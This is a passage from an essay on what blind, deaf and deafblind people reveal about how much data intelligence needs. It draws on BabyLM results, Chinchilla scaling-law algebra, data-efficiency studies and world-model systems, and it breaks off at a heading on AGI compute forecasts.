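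The fall from 53.6% to 6.6% measures only the effect of missing input at test time, so it isn't evidence that intelligence needs vision. A sighted person couldn't say whether a car they couldn't see would fit either. GPT-6 Astra kept whatever it had learned from images in training and lacked only the evidence it needed for these questions.

To find out what a model loses if it never learns from images, researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with images and one without, and then ask both questions about scenes described in words. If the text-only model answered as well, training on images would have added nothing needed for the task. This would be like giving a verbal test to people born blind. BabyLM's image track comes closest to this design, but its models are too weak to answer such questions.

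The 40-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and people is more relevant to the dispute over data. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from all the models by cause. They blamed 53% on misreading what was visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced, and 41% on failing to infer something hidden, such as a motive or an earlier event. Only 5% came from faulty logic. These models do well on many harder tasks, so weak vision evidently doesn't stop a system from reasoning well in other areas.

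### Practice on patterns without language

If language builds on what a child has already learned from the world, experience without language might prepare a machine to learn from text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a very abstract version of this idea. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step, following a rule that sets each cell's next state based on its neighbours. In this study, the rule was a small neural network with random settings. The language model had to predict what came next from earlier states of the grid, which requires working out something about the rule.

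The models trained on 164 million tokens of these patterns and then on ordinary text. They became up to 6% better at predicting language and reached a given level of performance up to 1.6 times as fast. The patterns helped more than 1.6 billion tokens of extra text did. They contain no words, objects or facts, so the models must have carried over a general skill, such as keeping track of regularities over a long sequence.

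*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (October 2026) disputes how useful it is to train models on synthetic patterns before language. When text was scarce, repeating it helped more than training on any of the synthetic patterns tested. Much of what the models gained from the patterns faded once they began learning language. Removing one element of the usual training set-up also improved the text-only models enough to close the gap with those trained on patterns first. The paper argues against putting all the synthetic data first, but doesn't rule out using it. Charpentier and colleagues similarly found in BabyLM that a mixture of natural and synthetic text worked better than either alone.

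Even if the original result holds, it is small compared with the human advantage. At the usually recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the models in the study by Lee and colleagues would have been trained on between 8 and 60 billion tokens. Cutting that by a factor of 1.6 leaves at least 5 billion, nearly 20 times as many as a hearing person gets by age 18.

The study is also weak evidence about how sight and touch prepare a child for language, since random grids are not much like a child's surroundings. For grammar, at least, Mayberry's study of deaf adults suggests that an earlier language is the most important preparation, since all of the adults had years of experience of the physical world.

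### How far present algorithms get

BabyLM shows a problem with orbital-decay's proposal to compare a person learning a new skill with a model learning from examples in its prompt. The organisers considered testing models through prompts but gave up because models trained on so little text don't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite work in which the parts of a network that support this ability appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 9 to 18 times what a person hears by age 18. Large language models can learn quickly from a prompt, but they first need far more language than any person gets, while people can learn from a few examples without that much exposure.

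Current algorithms therefore learn most of ordinary English grammar from as many words as a child hears, but little of the understanding a child has by then. Charpentier and colleagues also report that models trained on 100 million words are much worse than children at judging whether a remark is informative, relevant or true enough for a conversation.

Improvements have been modest. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, gave the Strict-Small problem to Qiushi Engine, an AI system that reads the literature, designs methods and runs experiments on its own. Its first model averaged 42.02 over nine tests, and a further round of research raised the score to 42.25, the highest on the public leaderboard on 8 September 2026. The best entry from any other team scored 41.80. The ten models compared in the paper scored between 36.1% and 40.7% on everyday physical actions,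 which is still close to guessing.

A better algorithm could still exist. BabyLM entries are small, with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters, and most come from university teams with limited computing power. Larger models usually learn more from the same text, though scaling laws imply a limit to how much data extra size can save. In 2024, entries that used more computation did markedly better. That link largely disappeared in the main tracks in 2025, when the organisers limited how many times models could read the text, so the effect of using far more computation on so little text remains mostly untested.

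The low scores also don't prove that the brain has a better algorithm, because the models get a child's words without a child's senses and start from random settings. A fairer test would combine a child's words with a full record of what the child saw, heard and touched, but no such record exists. NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) announces a new challenge for models that learn from more than text, and emphasizes long-term recordings from a child's point of view. But head cameras don't record touch, the sense that deafblind people depend on most.

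## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Blind, deaf and deafblind people differ in how much data they lose, when they lose it and whether they have a language. The table below compares the main groups. The shares of data lost come from Zimmermann's old estimates for the five senses. The last column rates the evidence for the outcome.

| Sense missing | Age of loss | Raw data lost | Access to language | Cognitive outcome | Main confound | Evidence |
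|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | Birth | 89% | Full, by ear | Ordinary verbal reasoning, strong memory, weaker on some spatial tasks | Selected samples, few non-verbal tests | Good |
| Hearing | Birth | 1% | Full, signed by parents | Ordinary or better non-verbal reasoning | Small groups; inherited deafness often spares the brain | Good |
| Hearing | Birth or early childhood | 1% | Late, or home sign only | Practical competence, lasting trouble with grammar, exact number and some tasks about beliefs | Little schooling, possible brain damage | Fair |
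| Both (Keller, Bridgman) | 19 months to 2 years | 90% after the illness | Almost none for five years, then English by touch | Outstanding in Keller, modest in Bridgman | Early sight and hearing, unusual teachers | Weak |
| Both, in part (Zagorsk students) | Both impaired by 5 at the earliest | Under 90%, and late | Russian from early childhood | University degrees | Years of sight and hearing | Weak |
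| Both, seldom completely | Birth or the first year or two | Up to 90% | Seldom full | Often severe difficulties, potential unknown | Brain damage, language deprivation, no suitable test | Thin |

The argument from missing senses depends on people who lost most of the sensory data early and still reached ordinary intelligence. Only people born blind clearly fit. Deaf native signers have lost too little data, Keller could see and hear for her first 19 months, and nobody knows how well people born deafblind would do if they had healthy brains and a full language.

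### How much data is missing

Premise 1 was that a missing sense removes most of a person's sensory data. This is false for deafness, and for blindness it depends on how the data is measured. The loss from blindness is about 97% at the receptors, 89% in Zimmermann's figures for the nerves, and less than half if LeCun is right that touch carries about as much data as vision.

The premise that these people receive much less sensory data is safest for those who can neither see nor hear. LeCun puts vision and touch about equal and hearing a little lower, and even by his estimate a totally deafblind person would lose nearly two thirds of the data. Zimmermann's figures put the loss at 90%, and the figures Byrnes recalled put it above 99.5%. But psychologists also know less about the intelligence of totally deafblind people than about that of the other groups.

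Most visual data is probably redundant, so a blind child probably loses much less than 89% of the useful data that a sighted child receives. Someone who thinks intelligence depends on the volume of sensory data could use this to explain blind people's abilities, but it would be inconsistent to then count all visual data when comparing a sighted child with a machine. If vision supplies only as much useful data as all the other senses together, its 250 terabytes by age 12 shrink to 30, and a sighted child's total falls from 280 terabytes to 60. That is less than the 80 terabytes that Llama 4 Scout's training text takes up in storage, although text is redundant too, so the two totals are not a proper comparison of information.

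### How good the evidence of ordinary intelligence is

Premise 2 was that people who lack a sense from early in life still reach ordinary general intelligence. How much evidence it needs depends on which claim about data it is meant to refute. A few clear exceptions are enough to refute the claim that nobody can become intelligent without the usual visual data, and the 20 blind adults whom Arcos and colleagues tested provide them, at least for verbal reasoning. Refuting the weaker claim that more visual data makes people somewhat more intelligent would require averages from large, representative samples, which researchers mostly don't have.

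Small samples can hide a moderate effect. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so when researchers compare 20 people with 22, chance alone gives the difference a margin of error of about nine points either way. Rindermann and colleagues tested 64 blind and 96 sighted children, which gives a smaller margin:

2 × 15 × √(1/64 + 1/96) ≈ 5 points

The blind children scored about two points below the sighted average on these spoken tests when each subtest counted equally. Allowing for chance, their true average could be anywhere from seven points below the sighted average to three points above it. This range doesn't account for the special schools, the poor access to print or the missing visual puzzles.

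There is good evidence that non-verbal reasoning is unharmed in deaf people who learned language early, but no comparable evidence for people born deafblind.

### What follows about volume

Premise 3 was that if the volume of data made people intelligent, losing most of it would leave them markedly less intelligent. This doesn't follow if each further terabyte helps less than the one before. A rough calculation shows how much room the evidence leaves for such a view. On Zimmermann's figures, a sighted person receives 9.3 times as much data as a blind person, which is 3.2 doublings. If blind children really were seven points behind, at the bottom of the range above, and missing data were the whole cause, each doubling would be worth about two points:

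7 points ÷ 3.2 doublings ≈ 2.2 points per doubling

The limit could be somewhat higher, because some of the children in that study had a little sight and so lost fewer doublings. The true figure could also be zero.

Two points per doubling of data makes little difference between a blind person and a sighted one. But if the same rate held further down, someone with a thousandth of a blind person's data, or about ten halvings, would lose another 22 points. Ability could also collapse suddenly below some minimum. The human cases can't rule out either possibility, because nobody in them has received so little data. Nobody has received ten times the normal amount either, so the cases can't show whether extra data would help. They support the conclusion that volume matters little, but only between roughly a tenth of the usual amount and all of it.

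Even within that range, blind people may do well because touch and hearing supply much of what they would have learned by sight, such as the shape of a cup. A learner with no other source for those facts might do much worse after losing the same number of bytes.

A blind child also learns from people who see. Someone had to look at a polar bear before anyone could tell a blind person that it is white. Blind people show that an individual can manage without visual data of their own while living among people who have it. No community exists in which nobody has ever seen anything, so researchers cannot check how well people would do without that help.

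Language models get the same kind of help from text, and far more of it. But LeCun argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people don't mention what everyone already knows, so much of what babies learn about the physical world never appears in text. Fridman replied that this knowledge appears indirectly. If someone teases a friend for knocking over a mug, a reader can infer that mugs fall and break. Fridman thought a machine could work out the physics from enough such jokes. Studying blind children can't settle this disagreement because they also learn how objects behave by handling and dropping them.

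### Thought without any senses

Everyone in the table has some working senses, so none of these cases shows that a mind can develop without sensory data. Keller could feel, smell and taste, and people born deafblind have touch and a sense of where their limbs are.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers considers the more extreme case of a person who has lacked every sense from birth, including the bodily ones. He knows of no such person, and thinks it very likely that one would never develop the ability to think. But he argues that other kinds of mind could think without ever having been able to sense anything.

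Chalmers argues that we can coherently imagine an AI system with no inputs that judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He holds that whatever we can coherently imagine is possible unless there is some specific reason to think otherwise, and he considers several possible reasons. One is the theory that every concept consists partly of sensory experience, which he finds plausible for "red" but not for "two". Others are theories that tie all thought to the body, to action or to the surrounding world. He thinks the good arguments for these theories show only that some thought depends on these things. He accepts that his replies are quick and far from conclusive.

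Chalmers thinks a mind without senses could reason about logic, numbers, causes and itself, but could not fully grasp redness, loudness, pain or what it is to walk. It also could not think about a particular thing, such as water or Barack Obama, except by description. If it could exchange text with people, it could think about Obama without relying on a description, because the name would connect it to people who had met or seen him. It would still have only a partial grasp of "red". In this one respect it would resemble a person born blind, who can talk sensibly about colours by relying on other people's knowledge of them.

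This argument is about whether such a mind could exist, so it provides little evidence about how much data one would need in order to learn. Chalmers uses an example from the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man created in an instant, floating in the air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart. The man senses nothing but still knows that he exists. He is created fully developed, so unlike a child or a language model, he never has to learn to think.

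Senses might also improve thinking without being necessary for it. Chalmers notes that visual imagery sometimes helps people with mathematics. But when OpenAI gave law school tests and other exams to versions of GPT-4 with and without image input, the two versions usually had equal or very close scores. Like the verbal tests of blind people, these text exams show no large benefit from vision.

### How far blindness should move the odds

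Readers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the evidence from blind people should change their minds. The rule multiplies their starting odds by how much more likely the evidence is on one view than on the other. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

Suppose someone starts by giving a 50% chance that the amount of raw sensory data has little effect on intelligence and a 50% chance that intelligence depends on it. They divide the second 50% equally among three of the several versions of the second view. The evidence is that people born blind, without brain damage, reason about as well as sighted people.

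| View | Probability before | Chance of this evidence if the view is true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume has little effect | 50% | 90% | 73% |
| Every terabyte helps equally | 17% | 2% | under 1% |
| Every doubling adds several points | 17% | 20% | 5% |
| The first tenth gives nearly all the benefit | 17% | 80% | 22% |

The 90% allows for blindness holding people back in other ways, such as through poor access to books. If intelligence depends on volume, the chance of the evidence is the average of 2%, 20% and 80%, which is 34%. The evidence is therefore 90/34, or about 2.6 times, as likely if volume has little effect. Someone who started with even odds would now put the odds that volume has little effect at 2.6 to 1, a probability of 73%. Someone who started 80% sure that intelligence depends on volume would end up 60% sure.

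This is a modest change. The evidence nearly rules out the simplest version of the volume view, but it raises the probability of another version, in which the first tenth of the data gives nearly all the benefit, from 17% to 22%. A person who holds the second version can accept everything researchers have found about blind people.

Multiplying by 2.6 again for each new group would be a mistake, because the cases are too closely related. Doing it twice more, for deaf and deafblind people, would raise the probability to 95%. Deaf native signers lose about 1% of the data, so every version of the volume view predicts that they will have ordinary intelligence, and finding that they do barely changes the probability.

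A second sample of blind people would also add little, because after the first result, most of the remaining support for the volume view is for the version that predicts blind people will do well. With the same illustrative numbers, a second result like the first raises the probability only from 73% to 78%. It would raise it even less if both teams had recruited well-educated volunteers.

Even an ideal study of people born deafblind might not help much in choosing between theories of how much data general intelligence needs. On Zimmermann's figures, deafblind people receive 9.8% of the usual sensory data and blind people receive 10.7%, so a theory that fits one group would fit the other nearly as well. The study would be more informative if LeCun is right about touch and hearing, because a deafblind person would then receive about a third of the usual data and a blind person more than half.

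### LeCun's best reply

LeCun can reply that touch and action also teach a child how the world behaves. A blind child can feel the weight of a cup, push it off a table and hear it break. The world models LeCun wants to build predict the results of actions, and a child can learn many of these results without sight.

He may have made a similar point himself. Pure Signal's *Frontier AI Daily Digest January 24, 2026* (2026), a second-hand summary of AI news, reports him as saying that people can live without sight and hearing but not without their other senses. If he said this, he overstated the need for smell, since Laura Bridgman lived for decades almost without it.

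The reply is good, but it implies that the huge amount of data passing through a child's eyes is not what makes the child capable. No modern measurement supports LeCun's high estimate for touch, which he could otherwise use to defend the emphasis on quantity.

The reply also fits poorly with LeCun's remark to Fridman that babies learn about gravity and objects mostly by observation and "really not even through interaction". Blind babies can't watch things from across a room, yet most eventually learn to reach for objects they hear, so babies can learn about objects without watching them, even if watching may be the usual way.

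The reply doesn't help the case for models trained only on text, which have neither sight nor touch. It also weakens the case for training on video alone, because a machine watching a recording can't move what it sees. If a blind child's own actions make up for the lack of sight, a machine might learn more per byte by controlling a robot or acting in a simulated world than by watching video.

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that intelligence doesn't require even a simulated body. They count an agent as intelligent if it has goals, makes predictions, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience. They think an agent must act and get consistent feedback to understand causes, but that it could do this on the internet, for example by trying ways to earn money and keeping those that work. They accept that a feel for physical objects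 may require a body, but say intelligence doesn't require it. LeCun would disagree, since he lists understanding the physical world among the essential features of intelligence. The human cases don't show who is right, because even a person born deafblind has a body and can feel the results of moving it.

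## Why people need so little data

Llama 4 Scout's training corpus is about 140,000 times as large as the 280 million tokens a hearing person encounters by age 18. If the volume of sensory data doesn't explain this gap, something else must. Researchers have proposed that evolution supplies much of what a learner needs, that the brain is far larger than any model, that it uses a better learning algorithm, and that people get more useful data because they look for the information they lack and have teachers. More than one of these could be true, and their effects could multiply. Four causes that each cut the data needed by a factor of 20 would together cut it by a factor of 160,000, which is more than the whole gap.

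### What the genome can hold

The human genome is a string of about 3.1 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA. Each base is one of four letters, so it holds at most two bits:

3.1 × 10^9 bases × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 0.8 gigabytes

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts the human genome at 3 gigabytes, which is about its size as a text file with one byte per letter. Each letter is one of four, so two bits are enough to store it, and the whole genome fits in about 750 megabytes. The smaller figure strengthens his argument that evolution can't have stored a trained network in the genome, since a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. The brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons that change strength with learning, so the genome has at most one bit for every 16,000 synapses.

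The genome is large enough to hold a design for the brain. According to a guess in the forum essay that Byrnes was answering, the code to train an AGI might fit in a few hundred lines, which would be tens of kilobytes. The genome could therefore specify how brain areas connect, how synapses change with experience and what feels good or bad, while experience sets the strength of each synapse.

A small genome can still greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Measuring how often a bent coin lands heads takes thousands of tosses, but the result fits in six bits, and a learner born with those bits could skip the tosses. The genome could hold a very large number of general facts, such as the scene statistics that Zheng and Meister estimate at a few bits each, but not a vocabulary or a map of the neighbourhood.

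The neuroscientists Anthony Zador and Alexei Koulakov call the genome's limited capacity a "genomic bottleneck". Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* describes their team's algorithm, which compresses a neural network into a much smaller description that a computer can unfold into a working network. Without further training, the unfolded network recognised images almost as well as leading AI systems and did well at video games such as Space Invaders. Zador suggests that the bottleneck may help make animals intelligent, because a genome that can't store every detail has to rely on an ability to adapt.

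The experiment shows that a short description can produce useful behaviour from birth, but not that the human genome contains enough information to explain human learning. Koulakov estimates that the wiring of the cortex could hold 280 terabytes, 400,000 times as much as the genome, and says that the algorithm can't yet compress a network that much. The team also had to work out what the network should do before compressing it. Evolution did the equivalent over billions of years, but not for skills such as reading and driving, which our ancestors didn't need.

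There is better evidence that priors of some kind matter. The forum essay describes a 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, who altered a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise its ladders, monsters and other objects. People finished the original game in under two minutes but took over 20 minutes on the version that hid the main visual cues. Most of these changes had little effect on a program that learned by exploring, because it had no prior knowledge of what the objects were for. A reader of the essay pointed to a system with built-in concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals, which learned similar games from nearly as little play as people need.

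These results don't show where human priors come from. A player may know about ladders from having climbed them. Evolution may also provide training data. Waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina before the eyes open, and some neuroscientists think these waves prepare the visual system much as initial training prepares a model. Sceptics reply that the waves carry very little information compared with what an adult brain holds, and that a newborn still has to learn language and most concepts.

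Patel also objects to the evolutionary explanation because a trained model still needs far more examples of each new skill than an educated person does, even if its first trillions of tokens only help it catch up with evolution. A programmer, for example, doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another language. This counts against the idea that evolution gave people only facts, but evolution could also have given them a better way of learning.

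### Inborn rewards

Patel says that evolution probably found the right settings and "loss functions" for learning, and he attributes to the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone the view that the loss functions mattered more. A loss function measures the error or failure that a learner tries to reduce. An ordinary language model has a simple one that measures how badly it predicts the next token. People have many inborn drives and rewards, including hunger, pain, curiosity and a response to social signals. On this view, people learn more from each hour because these drives direct their attention and signal which results matter.

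Curiosity provides the best support. In some Atari games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to do many things correctly before scoring any points, so a program that learns only from points may never score and have nothing to learn from. Agent57, which was also rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used set. But it practised for far longer than a person would, so it shows that inborn rewards can make learning possible, not that they make it as fast as human learning.

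A reward doesn't need much space in the genome. A rule such as "seek out what you can't yet predict" might take very few bits and affect everything a child does. However, it may be hard to rediscover the more specialised rewards that evolution found by trying out countless animals. According to the forum essay, Byrnes has written extensively about rewards but doubts that they explain much of the gap, and puts more weight on how the brain learns.

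Evidence from people born blind limits this explanation. Sighted babies may have an inborn interest in faces and eye contact, but babies born blind often grow up with ordinary verbal reasoning. The rewards that matter most for general intelligence must therefore also work through other senses, or have substitutes that do.

### How much data a larger brain could save

Larger models learn more from the same text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for this, usually called the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they trained with its help:

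loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is that from having too little data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from training runs.

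The formula implies a limit on how far size can make up for missing data. Start with a "compute-optimal" model, which has the lowest loss possible for its training compute. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so at the optimum, a slightly larger model trained on proportionally less data has the same loss. This happens when:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is then β/α times the data term, and the two together equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size term, so it can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, for which:

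B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Rearranging gives the saving:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, an infinitely large model needs about 8.5 times less data than a compute-optimal one. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original team's fitting program had stopped too early. They reconstructed the data from a published graph and got exponents of 0.3478 and 0.3658, which reduce the saving to a factor of about 7. The constants A and B cancel out, so the saving is the same for compute-optimal models of any size.

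Patel uses this argument, with a rounded factor of 10, to conclude that people must be on a different scaling curve. An infinitely large model trained on 280 million tokens would only match a compute-optimal model trained on about 2 billion. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the human brain is perhaps 15 to 20 times as large as a frontier model, judging by rumours and outside estimates of model sizes. Making a compute-optimal model that much larger, rather than infinitely large, would cut the data it needs by a factor of about four.

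One parameter per synapse may be too low an estimate. The forum essay cites a 2021 study in which an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. But much of what a neuron does may be irrelevant to thinking, and even an infinite number of parameters gives only the factor of 7 or 8.5.

### Where the formula may mislead

Developers rarely train the models they release compute-optimally because, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* explains, a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run. The compute-optimal ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts current practice at up to 2,000. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens would have that higher ratio. By the refitted formula, its size term is 0.126 and its data term 0.022, so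 most of its avoidable error comes from being small. An infinitely large model could match it with about 180 times less data, or 70 times less with the original constants. Patel's factor of 10 is therefore too low for comparisons with such a model, but even a 180-fold saving leaves a gap of nearly 800-fold.

The formula may also fail at the brain's ratio of tokens to synapses. A person who meets 280 million tokens and has 100 trillion synapses has about three tokens for every million synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula did badly on five training runs with under 0.4 tokens per parameter, which had losses up to 70% higher than runs with similar compute. They left these runs out of their main fit. But if all the sensory data in Zimmermann's estimates counts, at two bytes a token, a 12-year-old has received about 140 trillion tokens, or roughly one per synapse. The brain's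 place in the formula therefore depends on whether sensory data counts, which was the original dispute.

The standard formula assumes that size and data affect the loss independently. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this on hundreds of training runs and found errors of several percent where models were very large or very small for their data. They got better predictions by raising the sum of the size and data terms to a fitted power, which lets the benefit of one depend on the other. In their version, the reduction in data from infinite size has the same algebraic form, and their fitted exponents give a factor between about 2.6 and 8.6, depending on the set of runs. Correcting the formula therefore doesn't make size a better explanation for why people need so little data.

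A more basic problem is that people and models don't have equal loss. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) points out that current models predict upcoming words much better than human readers do, because they have enormous training data and stronger memory. A person with 280 million tokens is worse at predicting words, which is the task the formula measures, but may be better at planning a journey or learning to drive. We can't use the formula to work out how much data a larger network would save on those tasks.

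### Getting more from the same text

The standard formula also assumes that a model reads each token once, but developers can train on the same text repeatedly when text is scarce. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* cites evidence that up to four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, after which the benefit fades quickly. With too many passes, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting new text.

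Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could do with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's estimate for a person. Their baseline already used repeated passes and larger models. They improved on it with much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling parameters towards zero during training. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. They estimate that the baseline would need 2.29 times as much data to match an infinitely large model trained this way.

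They saved more data by training several models separately and averaging their predictions, which is called ensembling. Each model learns somewhat different patterns, and averaging cancels out some of their mistakes. They estimated that unlimited models of unlimited size would give a saving of 5.17 times. An ensemble of five models that they trained gave a saving of 3.75 times. Their largest models had only 0.14 tokens per parameter, so with enough weight decay, training can work well even below the ratio at which the five runs in the Chinchilla data did badly.

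The team reported a larger data saving, by a factor of 17.5, when they gave an existing model extra training in mathematics. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens did better than one trained on the full 73 billion. However, the starting model had already learned from a huge amount of text, and part of the gain came from fixing poorly chosen training settings.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further in *q0*, using 100 million tokens. They saved many versions of a model during training, made each new version learn partly from the predictions of the one before, and combined them with weights chosen on separate text. With 960 total passes through the data, they matched the loss of a standard baseline using 12.9 times less data. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that extra compute eventually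 made the loss worse under an earlier recipe for repeated data. They kept the loss falling by adjusting weight decay and learning rate to the size of each run and adding more models to the ensemble.

Another approach is to have a language model rewrite the available text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) reduced the data needed by a factor of 1.48 with simple rewriting, and by a factor of up to 1.80 by inserting explanations between parts of each document. The outside model that wrote the new text had learned from far more than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, so the true saving may be smaller.

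| Change | How many times less data for the same loss |
|---|---|
| Infinite size, from 20 tokens per parameter | 7–8.5 |
| Infinite size, from 2,000 tokens per parameter | 70–180 |
| Infinite size and strong weight decay | 2.3 |
| The same with unlimited ensembles | 5.2 |
| 960 passes and many linked models | 12.9 |
| Rewriting by an outside model | 1.5–1.8 |

These figures have different baselines and partly count the same benefit, so multiplying them exaggerates the total. Multiplying the two largest, 180 and 12.9, still leaves a gap of about 60-fold. This calculation also assumes that a method tested on 100 million tokens would work as well on trillions. Kim and colleagues predict that their own savings would persist with more data, but they tested this only up to 1.6 billion tokens.

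Byrnes objects that such methods are somewhat off-topic in a comparison with people. Repeating data is useful to a developer with plenty of compute and little text, but a person going over a memory is mostly not taking in anything new at the time. The 960 passes in *q0* total 96 billion tokens, which would take a person reading eight hours a day about 1,700 years. The brain replays recent experiences, including during sleep, but if it learned mainly this way, it would have to replay them much faster than people consciously think. When a reader suggested that the brain might run such simulations subconsciously, Byrnes said he didn't find this plausible.

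### A different learning algorithm

Byrnes thinks the brain uses a method AI researchers haven't discovered. He concedes that one could describe the brain as an enormous language model without contradiction, but thinks the description is wrong. People keep learning throughout life, while a language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training. Language models learn by directly imitating text, and Byrnes thinks the brain does nothing truly equivalent. He adds that the repeating circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model.

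He also thinks the brain relies on model-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring rewards. A model-based system also learns to predict what its actions will do, so it can compare plans or practise in imagination before acting. This predictive model is a version of the "world model" that LeCun wants to build.

EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system by Shengjie Wang and colleagues, shows how much data this can save. It learns a compact model of a video game, uses the model to look ahead from a few promising actions, and later reanalyses its old games with the improved model. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its average score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human benchmark is 1.

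A few huge wins raise that average. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on 15 games and fell short on the other 11. In Asterix it scored 62,000 against 8,500 for people, but in Private Eye it scored 100 against about 70,000. On nine games, people beat every learning system in the comparison. Most of these nine require long plans, careful exploration or patience, while the machines' easy wins tend to come in games that need quick reactions and give points often.

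Dreamer 4, a 2025 system by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft without playing it during training. It learned a simulation of the game from 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised inside the simulation. Earlier systems used 100 times as much data and did substantially worse. The system could learn most of what actions do from just 100 hours of recordings that included the players' keyboard and mouse actions. But 2,500 hours is still more than a year of full-time play.

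Byrnes thinks the amount of practice a system needs still matters when the practice is imagined. AlphaZero, a computer program, learned chess by playing about 40 million games against itself. Even if a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and simulated the rest, he would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how it learns. By that standard, a world model replaces real experience with simulated experience without making the learning itself as efficient as a person's.

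The forum essay instead concludes from the same systems that researchers already have most of the ingredients, including world models, replay and curiosity, and need to combine them at a larger scale. The brain probably doesn't use backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each parameter should change, but the biologically plausible alternatives haven't outperformed it on computers. This is a reasonable argument against a secret formula for updating synapses, but it is less relevant to Byrnes's proposal, which concerns how the whole system learns and plans.

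Self-driving cars show why it is hard to tell whether an AI needs so much data because it lacks the right algorithm or because it is too small. Waymo and Tesla already train inside learned simulations of the road, yet they still use data from far more driving than any person does. The essay's author blames the small computers in the cars. Tesla's widely used Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each, thousands of times fewer than the brain's synapses. Byrnes doubts that a larger computer would be enough. Testing a much larger driving model that doesn't have to fit in a car would help settle the question.

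### Choosing what to learn from

A learner who can choose questions may need far less data than one who can't. Zheng and Meister use the game of Twenty Questions as an example. A good yes-or-no question halves the remaining possibilities, so 20 such questions can pick out one item from about a million. Guessing one item at a time would take about 500,000 guesses on average, or 25,000 times as many. The player needs so few questions only because they know which ones divide the possibilities well and someone answers them truthfully.

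Children handle things that puzzle them, ask what words mean, and find out when they have made a mistake. A language model in its initial training gets a fixed stream of text, most of which people wrote for other purposes. A reader of the forum essay argued that models should need less data with the recent shift to training them on their own attempts, with feedback on the results, and that this shift is only the beginning of a larger change.

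The essay gives three reasons to doubt that carefully arranged lessons explain much of why people need so little data. Children learn most things without a curriculum, adults reach fluency faster by living among speakers than in a classroom, and sorting training text from simple to complex has brought little benefit in the BabyLM contests. But letting learners pursue what they don't understand is different from teaching them in a fixed order, and a child living among speakers of a language can still ask questions.

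AI companies' experience is a stronger objection. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes how they pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading rules for particular jobs. The models may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might try a textbook problem once or twice. Well-chosen examples and feedback have made models much more capable, but they still learn more slowly than people. Present-day models seem to learn less from good teaching than people do, and the difference may lie in priors, size or algorithm.

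### Which explanations the deprivation cases can test

The deprivation cases provide the most evidence about choice of data and teaching. Nicaraguan home signers saw other people count but didn't learn to do it themselves, and Helen Keller's vocabulary grew quickly only after Anne Sullivan began teaching her. Teaching is therefore necessary to explain some human skills, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the pupil still has to generalise from a few examples.

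People born without a sense have the same evolutionary history and learning algorithm as everyone else, and brains of roughly the same size, so their cases can't show which of the three explains why people need so little data. If a blind child learns well from a tenth of the usual data, the reason could be inborn priors, the brain's 100 trillion synapses or a superior learning algorithm.

Comparing people with machines doesn't separate the three factors either, because people and machines differ in all of them. Researchers would need to change one factor at a time, for example by training a much larger network with a known algorithm on as much data as a child gets. The largest models in the 200-million-token experiments had 1.4 billion parameters, and the brain has about 70,000 times as many synapses.

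## What the cases change in forecasts of data and compute

Many forecasts of when AGI will arrive are based on estimates of how much computation its training would take and when a developer could afford it. Forecasters use the brain as a guide because it is the only known example of human-level general intelligence. Evidence from blind, deaf and deafblind people is relevant only to the parts of these forecasts that rely on an assumption about the data humans learn from.

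### The lifetime anchor

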